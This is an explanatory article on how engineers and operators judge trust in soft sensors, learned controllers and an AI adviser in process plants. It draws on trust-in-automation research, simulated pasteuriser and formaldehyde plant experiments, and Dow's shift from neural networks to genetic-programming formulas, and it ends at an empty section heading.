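# How process engineers decide when to trust neural networks and learned controllers in industrial plants

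## Plant models, controllers and the meaning of trust

The process industries turn raw materials into fuels, chemicals, metals, paper and food. Computers make most of the routine adjustments in their plants, and for more than three decades engineers have also tried to use models built from recorded plant data there. Some of these models are neural networks, and many are simpler statistical models. They estimate quantities that instruments measure too slowly, warn of failing equipment, advise operators and, in a few plants, adjust the valves directly. A wrong estimate or adjustment can spoil a day's product or damage equipment, so engineers and operators have to decide how far to rely on each model, and on what evidence.

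### A distillation column and its layers of control

*Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022) explains plant operation using the example of a column that separates methanol from water. A heater at the bottom, the reboiler, boils the mixture. Methanol boils at about 65 °C and water at 100 °C, so the rising vapour grows richer in methanol from stage to stage, while water leaves at the bottom. A condenser turns the top vapour back into liquid, and part of that liquid, the reflux, runs back down the column and washes water out of the vapour. More reflux gives purer methanol but uses more steam, because the reboiler has to boil the returned liquid again.

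Instruments show the column's temperatures, pressures and flows immediately, but measuring purity usually requires analysing a sample in a laboratory. Plants usually take one sample per eight-hour shift or one a day (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024, *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*). Between samples, the operator infers purity from temperature. At constant pressure, a cooler top means purer methanol and a hotter bottom means purer water. When the temperatures drift, the operator adjusts the reboiler and the reflux before the product goes out of specification.

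*XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by researchers at the control-system maker ABB, distinguishes operators from process engineers by time pressure and background. Operators must respond quickly and rely heavily on experience of one particular plant. Process engineers have a stronger grasp of theory and more time, and they work on quality and efficiency over longer periods. An operator would respond to a sudden rise in a column's pressure, while a process engineer would investigate why the same column has used more steam every month since March.

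Simple feedback loops in the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's ordinary control computer, handle most of the minute-to-minute control. Each loop compares one measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and moves one valve to reduce the gap. The usual method is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which moves the valve according to the size of the gap, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Such a loop needs almost no model of the column beyond whether opening the valve raises or lowers the measurement.

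Above the loops, many plants run model predictive control (MPC), the main kind of advanced process control, which uses a model to forecast the whole column and picks the moves with the best forecast. In the notation of Kubosawa and colleagues, slightly simplified, it solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_N}\ \sum_{t=0}^{N}\ell(s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the column at step $t$, $a_t$ is the set of moves, $f$ is the model and $\ell$ is a cost that engineers choose, such as a penalty on impure methanol plus the price of steam. Limits on valves and temperatures are further constraints. The controller applies the first move, takes new readings and solves the problem again.

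The operator supervises all this, sets targets and limits, and can switch the MPC off and run the column by hand. Interlocks are simple safety functions that work independently of the control system. For example, if the column pressure passes a fixed limit, an interlock cuts the steam, whatever the controller or the operator is doing.

Kotriwala and colleagues point out that plants run with a high degree of autonomy in stable production but have very little support during start-ups, shutdowns and upsets. Plant records also contain the least data on these conditions, so any model that engineers build from the records has less to learn from there.

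### Where a learned model would sit

A soft sensor estimates a quantity that is slow or hard to measure from readings that are always available. On the methanol column, it would read temperatures, pressures and flows and show an estimated purity every minute. Refineries also need such estimates. The soft sensor for the debutanizer column in *Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* (2026) uses seven such readings, including the reflux flow and the temperature on the sixth tray, to estimate how much butane remains in the bottom product. The formula can be simple. The refinery in *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) already had a sensor for the impurity in a similar column that used three of eleven available variables.

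A soft sensor does not move any equipment by itself. But if its estimates prove reliable, Lawrence and colleagues write, engineers usually connect it to a control loop as if it were an instrument and hand the application over to the operator. An error in the estimate then leads to a wrong valve position.

A predictive maintenance model estimates wear or predicts failures. It might use vibration data from the column's reflux pump to produce a forecast for a maintenance engineer, who can plan weeks ahead and knows enough to judge whether the forecast makes sense. Operators and production schedulers want shorter-term warnings from the same model. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary inspection, and a missed failure may stop the column.

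A learned controller chooses control moves, and engineers either fit it to data or use reinforcement learning, in which a program finds it by trial and error in a simulator. It could replace a feedback loop, tune one, or take the place of the MPC and send setpoints to the loops below. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) favour the last of these roles for processes that engineers already understand well, because proven controllers underneath then keep the plant stable.

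How much authority to give the model is a separate choice from where to place it. In advisory mode, the model proposes a value and a person decides whether to enter it. In closed loop, its output goes to the process without anyone approving each move. Kotriwala and colleagues expected most industrial machine learning to stay advisory. A recent example is a system for separating 1-butene that the chemicals company Evonik described in November 2026. The system, in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, shows recommended operating points on a dashboard and leaves the decision to the operator. The company reports about six percent less steam per unit of product in the first applications.

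### Fitting a neural network, and its training range

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A small one for the methanol column might have ten units. Each unit would multiply the column's readings by weights, add the results and pass the sum through an S-shaped curve. The purity estimate is a weighted sum of the ten units' outputs. To fit the network, engineers pair each laboratory purity with the readings from the same moment, and a program adjusts the weights in small steps to shrink the average squared gap between estimate and laboratory value. One sample a shift gives only 1,095 pairs a year. Engineers usually discard readings with no matching laboratory value, according to Lawrence and colleagues. The fit therefore constrains the formula only around the laboratory samples. Two networks can agree closely over every feed and flow in the record and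 differ widely beyond it. With S-shaped units, the estimate also flattens out far from the data, regardless of the actual purity. The region that the data or simulations cover is called the model's training range.

Engineers hold back some of the pairs to test the fitted network. This test detects a network that has memorised its examples, but it cannot detect failure outside the training range because the held-back pairs come from the same months of operation as the rest.

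One remedy is to widen the range of the training data with a simulator. Evonik's engineers found that plant history covers a fraction of possible states, so they built a physical simulation, checked it against operating data, ran more than a million scenarios and trained their models on the results. This probably helps a good deal with rare combinations of feed and temperature, but not with physics that the simulation leaves out. Plants also drift. Lawrence and colleagues describe two routine repairs for this. Engineers can retrain the model on recent data or, more popularly, shift the soft sensor's output towards the latest laboratory results.

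### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for how people treat such systems. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the person uses the system, overrides it or switches it off. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust the MPC and still leave it off because setting it up takes more effort than it saves, or may use a soft sensor they barely trust because the shift is too busy for anything else. So a log showing that a controller runs 95 percent of the time records reliance and is only indirect evidence of trust.

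Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. Lee and See use "overtrust" to mean trust that exceeds a system's capability and "distrust" to mean trust that falls short of it. Overtrust can lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse.

An operator on the methanol column might over-trust the soft sensor when a supplier delivers feed containing a little acetone. Acetone boils at 56 °C, so it gathers at the top of the column and lowers the temperature there. In the soft sensor's data, a cooler top always went with purer methanol, so its purity estimate rises. The operator, who has watched the sensor match the laboratory results for a year, cuts the reflux to save steam. The product, already contaminated with acetone, now takes in more water too, and nobody finds out until the next sample, up to eight hours later.

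As an example of under-trust, suppose upstream instruments detect a drop in feed flow, and the MPC correctly forecasts its arrival at the column and cuts reflux and steam in advance. The operator sees no reason for the lower reflux, switches to manual and runs the column with a generous margin, which wastes steam all night. Kotriwala and colleagues say operators losing confidence in MPC and deactivating it is a known problem in the industry, and they expect the same to happen with unexplained machine-learning models. Lee and See cite an older case from Shoshana Zuboff's fieldwork, published in 1988, in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers.

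The acetone case shows why a single overall level of trust is too coarse. The operator was right about the sensor on ordinary feed but wrong about it on that night's feed. The operator's trust lacked what Lee and See call specificity, which means that trust differs between the parts of a system and changes as its capability changes.

### Four kinds of evidence

Lee and See divide the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it that way). Plant engineers assess these grounds through the system's track record, whether it responds in the correct direction, whether it has limits with a fallback, and the reasons for a particular output.

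A track record compares a model's past outputs with what later happened in the plant. Lawrence and colleagues describe how engineers build one for soft sensors. After testing the model on held-back data, engineers install it in the DCS and monitor it for some time. They calculate its typical error and its correlation with laboratory results, and check whether its estimates follow the laboratory trend. If the estimates are poor, they check the inputs for a failed instrument or an upset before changing the model. These checks provide good evidence about the conditions that occurred during the trial, but a year of data without acetone provides no evidence about how the model performs when acetone is present.

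Engineers can use physics to check whether a model responds in the right direction. More reflux should raise methanol purity, so they know in advance the sign of the gain (how much and in which direction an output settles after a one-unit change in an input). A model can match the plant's records and still get that sign wrong, because operators raise reflux when purity falls, and high reflux therefore often coincides with low purity in the records. A controller built on that pattern would cut reflux to correct low purity.

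Limits with a fallback restrict how far a model can act and specify what takes over when it fails. Engineers might let a learned controller shift the reflux setpoint by at most five percent, and return the column to its ordinary control loops if a thermometer fails. Such limits don't change the model's accuracy, but they make it reasonable to use a model that nobody fully trusts, because they reduce the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition. They protect equipment better than product. In the acetone case, every reading could stay within its normal bounds, so no interlock would act.

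Explanations of a particular output often use feature importance, a ranking of the inputs by how much each contributed. Kotriwala and colleagues argue that people in a control room need an explanation of the current prediction more than one of the whole model, in a form they can absorb under time pressure. It is hard to say how such a ranking would affect the operator in the acetone case. If top temperature ranked first, the operator might ask why the top had cooled, or might equally be reassured, since an experienced operator would have relied on top temperature anyway. Kotriwala and colleagues also cite research in which more transparency made people worse at catching a model's large mistakes, apparently because of information overload, and they present their own claims as theses that still need testing.

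### From simulation to working plants

Published research makes learned models seem more common in plants than they are. Lawrence and colleagues sorted 534 publications on soft sensors from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 414 used industrial data and 13 reported industrial use. Two of the 13 used neural networks, both of older, shallow kinds, and none of the 87 publications on deep networks reported industrial use. Companies do not publish everything they run, as Lawrence and colleagues note, so the true number of industrial uses is certainly higher.

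Control lags further behind. Lawrence and colleagues described uses of reinforcement learning on physical systems as "sparse" and found them mostly in the tuning of PID loops or on small rigs such as connected water tanks. A year later, Bloor and colleagues described a "persistent gap" between simulation studies and industrial deployment, and suggested that the amount of trial and error the algorithms need may be the cause. A simulator can supply the trials if it is good and fast enough. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), which demonstrates its method on a simulated industrial polymerisation reactor, notes that detailed models of chemical processes are often too slow to generate that much data.

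Safety limits are a harder obstacle. The standard way to add constraints to reinforcement learning keeps the average violation over many runs below a threshold, but a pressure limit on a column has to hold on every run. Bloor and colleagues review several methods that come closer to meeting this requirement, and conclude that safety-critical plants still need explicit guarantees that research has yet to provide.

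Engineers also can't easily work out from old records how a new controller would have performed. The basic method weights each recorded run by how likely the new controller would be to make the same moves, relative to how likely the old one was. Most industrial controllers always make the same move in the same situation, so wherever the new controller would have done something else, the weight is zero and the record gives no information about how it would have performed. Engineers therefore lose the easiest way to establish a track record and have to rely on simulation or a cautious trial on the plant.

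Some learned controllers have been tried in operation. Bloor and colleagues describe one for acidity in open photobioreactors (ponds or channels for growing algae) that began by imitating an ordinary PID loop and then adjusted itself daily. Other researchers used records of manual operation to train a temperature controller for an industrial dividing wall column (a distillation column with an internal partition), then refined it on the plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) draws on a deployment in a research factory and warns of further technical, organisational and economic difficulties in commercial plants.

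Suppliers have meanwhile started to sell the technique as a standard product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a new version of the Japanese company's CENTUM control system, on sale since 19 November 2026, that supports "AI control" and includes "AI estimation", a soft sensor. Lawrence and colleagues had listed the extra engineering and software work among the reasons so few plants tried reinforcement learning. A packaged function removes some of that work, but each buyer still has to establish that the controller will stay within the limits of the buyer's plant.

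## Trust experiments in simulated pasteurisation and formaldehyde plants

Much of the research on trust in process control uses simulated plants, because researchers can't cause faults in a working plant to see how its operators react. In a simulation, they can introduce a pump fault of a known size and ask participants about their trust a few minutes later. The best-known experiments simulated a small milk pasteuriser whose automatic control followed fixed rules. A more recent one simulated a formaldehyde plant with an AI adviser.

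### A pasteuriser with a faulty pump

In the pasteuriser task, raw milk collects in a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a three-way valve. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run empty. The operator adjusts the steam by hand but can run the pump in manual or automatic mode. In manual mode the operator types in a target flow, and in automatic mode the pump matches the flow of milk into the plant.

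Muir and Moray reported two experiments with this task in 1996. The fullest description is in Jieun Lee's 2020 doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Lee (not the Lee of Lee and See) reprogrammed the plant to repeat the work. The pump's control can deliver a different flow from the one requested, and its display can show a different flow from the one delivered. In the reprogrammed version, control and display were each either accurate, always 10 percent too high, or randomly wrong by a small amount, which gave nine versions of the plant.

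After each run, operators marked 100-millimetre lines to rate, among other things, how much they trusted the pump, how well they could predict its behaviour and how far they could count on it to do its job. The simulator recorded the share of milk successfully pasteurised, the number of manual pump adjustments and the time in automatic mode.

Muir and Moray found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Losing trust over such a fault can be reasonable, because a wrong flow reading may waste no milk while the pump runs automatically but matters as soon as the operator has to take over.

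A fault in one function of a component also reduced trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component or in other systems. An operator who had seen a false reading on the pump's display might therefore doubt the pump's control too, but trust the three-way valve as before. In Lee and See's terms, trust had some specificity, at the level of whole components.

Operators used the automation when they trusted it and worked manually when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. This saves effort while the automation works, but an operator who has stopped watching will notice a failure late.

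### Weighing trust against self-confidence

John Lee, later the co-author of Lee and See, ran two further pasteuriser studies with Moray. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, introduced faults and followed trust from one run to the next. Leaving out the effects of the previous run's performance and faults, their model has the form

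$$T_t=\phi\,T_{t-1}+a\,P_t-b\,F_t+e_t$$

Here $T_t$ is trust on run $t$, $P_t$ is the plant's performance, $F_t$ is the size of any fault and $e_t$ is the unexplained remainder. $\phi$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous run's trust carries over. Suppose $\phi$ is 0.6 and a single fault lowers trust by 20 points. If nothing else changes, trust is 12 points below its earlier level one run later, about 7 below after two runs and about 4 below after three. So trust drops at once and recovers gradually, even if the pump works perfectly after the fault.

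According to Jieun Lee's summary of the 1992 experiment, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered while the fault continued. The performance term may explain this recovery, since operators who learn to work around a fault regain some of the lost output, and their trust may rise with it.

In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), Lee and Moray also asked operators how confident they were in their own manual control. Operators generally used the automatic controllers when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise. A model combining trust, self-confidence and each person's habitual preference accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variation in use of the plant's three automatic controllers.

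Two people can therefore trust a controller equally but use it differently. If both rate their trust at 60 out of 100, a veteran with a self-confidence of 80 will probably run the pump by hand, and a newcomer at 40 will leave it on automatic. The veteran may judge the controller accurately but overrate manual control. A plant manager who sees the veteran switching the controller off could then wrongly conclude that it needs to be more reliable.

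### What survived replication

Muir had taken a theory of trust from psychologists' work on relationships between people. In that theory, trust rests first on predictability (the other party behaves consistently), then on dependability (one can count on them in general), and finally on faith that they will cope with new situations. Muir and Moray expected operators' trust in the pump to develop in the same order but found the reverse, with faith coming first. Other researchers cited this result widely, and Lee and See drew on the three elements for their categories of purpose, process and performance.

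In Jieun Lee's replication, dependability was the best single predictor of overall trust from the start, ahead of faith. Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba trained for at least eight sessions and then ran all nine versions of the plant. Three were excluded from the analysis because they let the main vat run empty. At each of four points, from the first use of the automatic pump to a session with no faults, dependability accounted for 86 to 92 percent of the differences in overall trust between people, compared with 26 to 69 percent for faith. In a second replication, with engineering students of both sexes, dependability was again the best predictor at first, but faith became the best once participants understood how all the subsystems worked. Another replication, published by Long and colleagues in 2022, also did not find that trust started from faith.

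These results are good evidence against the claim that trust starts from faith, but weaker evidence that it starts from dependability. Nine people are very few for comparing three closely related predictors. The questionnaire also measured dependability with "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" and trust with "To what extent do you trust the pump?" Many people would take those as the same question, so they would probably give similar answers to both.

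FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome of the first Tsukuba experiment as "failed" in its entry for the 1996 paper, *Trust in automation. Part II*. That label is fair for the finding about the order in which trust develops, but too broad for the other findings.

Trust was still correlated with use of automatic control. In the first Tsukuba experiment, it correlated at 0.31 with time in automatic mode and at −0.48 with the number of manual adjustments. However, these figures pool 324 runs by only nine people, three of whom always ran the pump manually and three always automatically. The correlations therefore mostly reflect differences between people, and are weak evidence of whether someone switches the pump to manual when their own trust falls.

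The effect of harmless faults partly persisted. A randomly wrong display lowered average trust from 83 to 75 out of 100, while the average score fell only from 93.5 to 92.8 percent. Control faults had no statistically significant effect on trust, even though scores were lowest, at about 91 percent, when the pump always delivered 10 percent too much. Average trust was about four points lower with that fault than with accurate control, but a difference that small can't be distinguished from chance with nine people. In interviews afterwards, nine of the twelve students said they had noticed errors but could not tell control errors from display errors. That may help explain why distrust spreads within a component, since an operator who can't tell which function is faulty has little reason to keep trusting either the control or the display.

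The largest change from Muir and Moray's original experiment was in how much participants used the automation. The Tsukuba students left the pump on automatic for about 64 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent in the original. Jieun Lee suggests that people had become used to automation in the three decades between the experiments, but also that the students found manual control difficult and lacked confidence in it. The second explanation fits Lee and Moray's rule.

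### Four kinds of support in a formaldehyde plant

An operator with an AI adviser keeps control of the plant and has to decide whether to follow the advice, often while alarms are sounding, whereas the pasteuriser's operators had to decide whether to hand over one pump. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) simulated this situation in a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The 92 participants had an average age of 25 and were mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino. Each had a short video and 30 to 45 minutes of training, then dealt with three upsets lasting 15 to 18 minutes each.

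The researchers divided participants equally into four groups, adding one form of support at a time:

- The baseline group had procedures on paper and a list of alarms all in the same colour.
- The priority group also had paper procedures, but colours marked each alarm's priority.
- The screen group had coloured alarms and could open the procedures on a display.
- The AI group had everything the screen group had, plus a box with the adviser's suggestions.

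Two of the upsets concern the methanol storage tank. As a pump draws methanol out, nitrogen has to flow in to replace it, or the pressure falls and the tank may implode. In the tank-pressure upset, the automatic nitrogen control fails and the operator has to set the flow by hand. In the nitrogen-supply upset, the main nitrogen source fails. The operator has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the methanol pump in the meantime.

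The reactor-cooling upset is harder. A cooling-water control fails and manual adjustment doesn't help, so the operator has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to repair it on site. Until the repair is done, the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating amid a flood of alarms.

### How the AI adviser worked

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues built the adviser from two parts. The main part is an influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links readings, possible faults, available actions and the cost of each outcome. It is not a neural network, and they derived most of its probabilities from physical equations, such as the gas law for the tank's pressure, instead of fitting them to plant records.

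The diagram detects a fault by looking for readings that don't belong together. For readings $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$, it calculates

$$\mathrm{conf}(\epsilon)=\log\frac{P(\epsilon_1)\times\cdots\times P(\epsilon_n)}{P(\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n)}$$

A positive value means the readings occur together less often than they would if unrelated. Suppose the nitrogen control is on automatic 90 percent of the time and the flow is low 5 percent of the time, but both are true only 0.1 percent of the time. The ratio is 0.045 divided by 0.001, or 45, and its logarithm is positive. The program then adds a possible fault to the list of readings and recalculates. If a failed control valve has a probability of 0.1 percent and accounts for nearly all the cases of low flow on automatic, the ratio falls to about 0.05. The logarithm turns negative, and the program reports the valve as the likely fault.

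Next, the diagram forecasts the tank's condition for ten one-minute steps and compares the possible actions by expected utility:

$$EU(a_i)=\sum_j U(a_i,h_j)\,P(h_j\mid\epsilon)$$

Here $a_i$ is an action, $h_j$ is an outcome, $P(h_j\mid\epsilon)$ is the outcome's probability given the readings, and $U$ is its value. A tank explosion counts as a loss of about a million dollars. The program recommends the action with the highest total.

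Influence diagrams work best with ranges, so their advice is coarse. In the tank-pressure upset, the diagram recommended manual control with a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The adviser's other part, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, narrowed this to 5.6. During training, the network lost reward in proportion to how far the process readings were from their targets. The adviser uses the network's value only if it falls inside the diagram's range, and otherwise shows the operator the range. A mistake by the network could therefore make the advice less precise but could not take it outside that range.

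The designers built the tank model for the two tank upsets. They considered a model of the whole plant infeasible and built a smaller one just for the reactor-cooling upset. The experiment therefore tested the adviser only on problems its designers had prepared it for.

### Faster reactions to the simpler upsets

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the screen group with the AI group, which differed only in that the AI group had the adviser. The table gives average times for 21 people in each group. Reaction time is the time from the fault to the switch from automatic to manual control. Response time is the time from the fault to the main corrective action, except in the reactor-cooling upset. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the adviser had no effect.

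| Upset | Measure | Screen group | AI group | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure | Reaction time | 276 s | 107 s | below 0.01 |
| Tank pressure | Response time | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply | Reaction time | 267 s | 63 s | below 0.01 |
| Nitrogen supply | Response time | 361 s | 155 s | below 0.01 |
| Reactor cooling | Reaction time | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| Reactor cooling | "Response time" | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

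In the last row, a longer response time is better. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) defines response time in the reactor-cooling upset as a survival time, or how long the operator kept the reactor's temperature from spiking. The AI group did slightly worse by this measure, though the difference could easily be chance.

The 2025 paper reanalyses the simulator logs of 87 participants from all four groups. In both tank upsets, the AI group restored the pressure faster and set off fewer alarms than the screen group. In the nitrogen-supply upset, the AI group's settings were also more accurate and the consequences less severe. But the proportion of people who failed to bring the plant under control did not differ significantly in any of the three upsets, so there is no good evidence that the adviser prevented failures.

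Part of the gain in speed probably came from earlier warning. The adviser detected faults early, sometimes within the first two minutes, while the other groups had to wait for an alarm. A fault detector that made no recommendations might have produced some of the same improvement, but no group in the experiment received early warnings alone.

In the reactor-cooling upset, colour-coding the alarms seems to have helped more than the AI did. Amazu and colleagues found that the priority group kept the reactor stable for longer than the baseline group (p = 0.002) and failed less often (p = 0.034). They made about thirty comparisons between the groups, so one or two would fall below 0.05 by chance, and the failure result is weak on its own. Still, both results favour the priority group, and coloured alarms cost far less than an AI adviser.

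### Workload

Mietkiewicz and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2024 paper that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload, which is a stronger claim than their results support. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental, physical and time demands, effort, performance and frustration. The overall score did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59). Of the six parts, only frustration was lower in the AI group.

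In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) reanalysed sensor data from 41 participants, adjusting most measures for each person's baseline. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the groups with and without the AI adviser. Pupils were significantly smaller in the AI group, averaging about 3.3, compared with 3.5 to 3.6 in the other group, presumably in millimetres (p = 0.003). Pupils widen with mental effort, so the adviser may have made the task easier.

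There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The statistical model appears to treat one person's readings from different upsets as independent, which would overstate the certainty of any difference. Pupils also shrink in brighter light, and the AI group had an extra box of text, which may have changed how much light reached their eyes. The frustration scores and pupil data are compatible with a somewhat easier task, but they do not prove that workload fell in general.

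### Support and situation awareness

Situation awareness means knowing what the plant is doing, why it is doing it and what it is likely to do next. An operator needs it most when the advice is wrong. Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured it in two ways. On a questionnaire that participants filled in after each upset, the screen and AI groups did not differ significantly on any of ten items. The researchers also used the situation present assessment method (SPAM), asking three questions during the upset and scoring the answers from 1 to 5. On SPAM, the AI group scored significantly lower overall, and lower on monitoring and intervention, but not on planning.

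They suggest that people relied too heavily on the adviser, plausibly because it removes some of the steps by which an operator would find out what had gone wrong. An ordinary procedure takes the operator through troubleshooting, action and checking, while the adviser gives only the necessary actions. Muir and Moray's result that people monitor trusted automation less is consistent with this.

The measurement has a serious problem, however. Amazu and colleagues list different questions for the AI group. The other groups had to say which alarm needed checking first and why, while the AI group had to answer "What is the AI decision support system about?" Someone could understand the tank well and still answer that poorly. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the AI group faced its first question as early as the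 second minute, when most others had until about the sixth.

The question after the intervention is better evidence. All participants had to say what would now change in the system and why, and their answers seem to be the basis of the "intervention" score, on which the AI group did significantly worse. The loss of awareness is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. The researchers who scored the answers also knew which participants had the adviser, because they were asking them about it.

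Over-reliance doesn't explain everything Amazu and colleagues observed either. Many people in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the adviser only when they realised they were short of time. Several didn't notice its suggestions straight away. Others tried to follow the procedure and the adviser together, thought the two conflicted and gave up on the adviser. These participants may have lost track of the plant because they were dividing their attention between two sets of instructions. Merging the two might help them more than warnings about over-reliance.

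The researchers recommend that operators try their own judgement before the control room shows them the AI's suggestions. This might preserve operators' awareness, but it would also remove the early warning that probably produced much of the gain in speed. One compromise, which the experiment did not test, would be to announce the suspected fault at once but show the recommended action only when the operator asks for it.

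### Students and working operators

Experiments with students are a good way to compare designs. All four groups faced the same upsets, so the large difference in reaction time to the nitrogen-supply failure is hard to explain without the adviser. Comparisons between upsets are less reliable because everyone met them in the same order. The reactor-cooling upset came last, so its difficulty can't be separated from the effects of fatigue and practice.

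The benefit may not be as large in a working control room. A student with 45 minutes of training has little reason for self-confidence, so by Lee and Moray's rule should accept help more readily than an experienced operator. An operator who has dealt with dozens of nitrogen failures might gain less from the adviser, or override it more often. Experienced operators might also keep better track of the plant while following advice, because they already know what the suggested action will do.

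Short sessions also change what people expect. The Turin participants dealt with three emergencies in about an hour and knew something would go wrong, whereas an operator may go months without one. Over that time, operators find it harder to keep monitoring, and their trust has longer to grow. An hour in a simulator also can't show whether operators lose skill over years of taking advice. Jieun Lee adds that people in a simulator know they are safe and face no penalty for mistakes. She also cites a study of professional rail operators in which predictability was an important part of trust. An operator who has to plan around a controller every day may well care more about its consistency than a student does.

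The formaldehyde experiment also provides little evidence about calibrated trust. Amazu and colleagues asked the AI group to rate their trust in the AI's recommendations, but left their answers about AI support to be analysed in later work. None of the upsets included a deliberately wrong diagnosis by the adviser, so following it was generally a good policy and the experiment could not distinguish justified trust from blind trust. Distinguishing the two would require an adviser that is sometimes wrong and operators who know the plant well enough to notice.

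## Soft sensors at Dow and in Japanese plants

Two of the fullest published accounts of soft sensors in working plants come from Dow Chemical and from Japan. Dow's engineers switched from neural networks to short formulas. In Japan, 15 companies reported which soft sensors they used and what went wrong with them.

### Why Dow turned away from neural networks

Dow began using neural networks in the early 1990s. *Industrial Evolutionary Computing*, a 2007 conference tutorial by Kordon, Smits and Kotanchek, gives the slogan of the time as "We'll turn data into gold" and calls the result a "maintenance nightmare". Neural soft sensors were sensitive to process changes and needed frequent retraining. Few were still in use after three years, though the tutorial gives no figures.

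In their patent application *Inferential Sensors Developed Using Three-Dimensional Pareto-Front Genetic Programming*, Smits and Kordon (2010) write that neural networks often perform poorly outside the range of their training data, which in a chemical plant "could have disastrous consequences". They add that a neural network may require special software and training.

Credibility was another problem. Kordon, Castillo and colleagues write in *Application Issues of Genetic Programming in Industry* that process engineers prefer equations and "usually don't hide their distaste toward black boxes". Anyone with high-school mathematics can read a short formula, and an engineer can type it straight into the plant's control computer.

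Dow had been developing such formulas since 1997. Kordon and Smits describe a system in operation since November of that year, which began with a soft sensor for one reactor. Dow later used the same approach for other quantities, including NOx emissions from gas turbines.

All of these accounts come from people who developed the alternative, and Kotanchek's company helped write software for it. Other companies seem to have been happier with neural networks. Chemical Processing's *Soft sensors win hard jobs* (2006) treats "neural-network-based inferential calculators" as another name for soft sensors and quotes a process control consultant at the chemicals company SABIC praising them. Dow's complaints are good evidence of the problems its own engineers had with neural soft sensors, but not evidence that the sensors failed everywhere.

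### How genetic programming finds a formula

In ordinary regression, an engineer chooses the form of an equation and a program fits its constants. Genetic programming searches for the form as well, treating each formula as a tree of nodes. The formula $a+b\,R/F$ for the methanol column, where $R$ is the reflux and $F$ the feed, has seven nodes: two constants, two readings and three operations.

The program starts with a population of typically 100 to 1,000 formulas, most or all of them random. It scores each one on three measures, which Smits and Kordon describe. Accuracy is how well the formula reproduces the plant's records. Complexity can be the number of nodes, though Dow's version adds a penalty for nesting one operation inside another. Smoothness is how close the formula comes to a straight line.

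The program breeds new formulas by picking three to five at random, taking the two most accurate and swapping a branch between them. For example, $R/F$ in one formula might change places with a difference between two tray temperatures in the other. The program occasionally makes a mutation, such as changing a division to a multiplication. It then pools the old and new formulas, keeps those with the best scores and repeats the process, usually for a few hundred to a thousand generations.

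The three measures conflict, so one formula is rarely best on all of them. The program returns the Pareto front, the set of formulas that no other candidate improves on in one measure without doing worse in another. Leaving smoothness aside, suppose a five-node formula has a typical error of 0.9 percentage points of purity, two nine-node formulas have errors of 0.4 and 0.6, and a 40-node formula has an error of 0.38. The nine-node formula with an error of 0.6 drops out, and the other three form the front. Most engineers would choose the nine-node formula with an error of 0.4, because 31 more nodes reduce the error by only 0.02 points.

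People make this last choice, and at Dow they included the process engineers who knew the plant. Kordon, Castillo and colleagues describe a soft sensor for propylene in a distillation column. The developers started with 6,900 records and 23 possible inputs, which they cut to seven. Five runs then produced 12 formulas on the front, each accounting for 97 to 98 percent of the variation in the data. The process engineers tried the formulas on what-if scenarios, considered whether they made physical sense, and favoured a mixture of inputs so that one broken instrument would not disable every formula. They chose four, which went into operation together in May 2004.

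The developers accept that formulas found this way are typically less accurate than neural networks. Dow gave up some accuracy on familiar data for formulas that were easier to maintain and that it hoped would behave better on unfamiliar data.

### Inside and outside the training range

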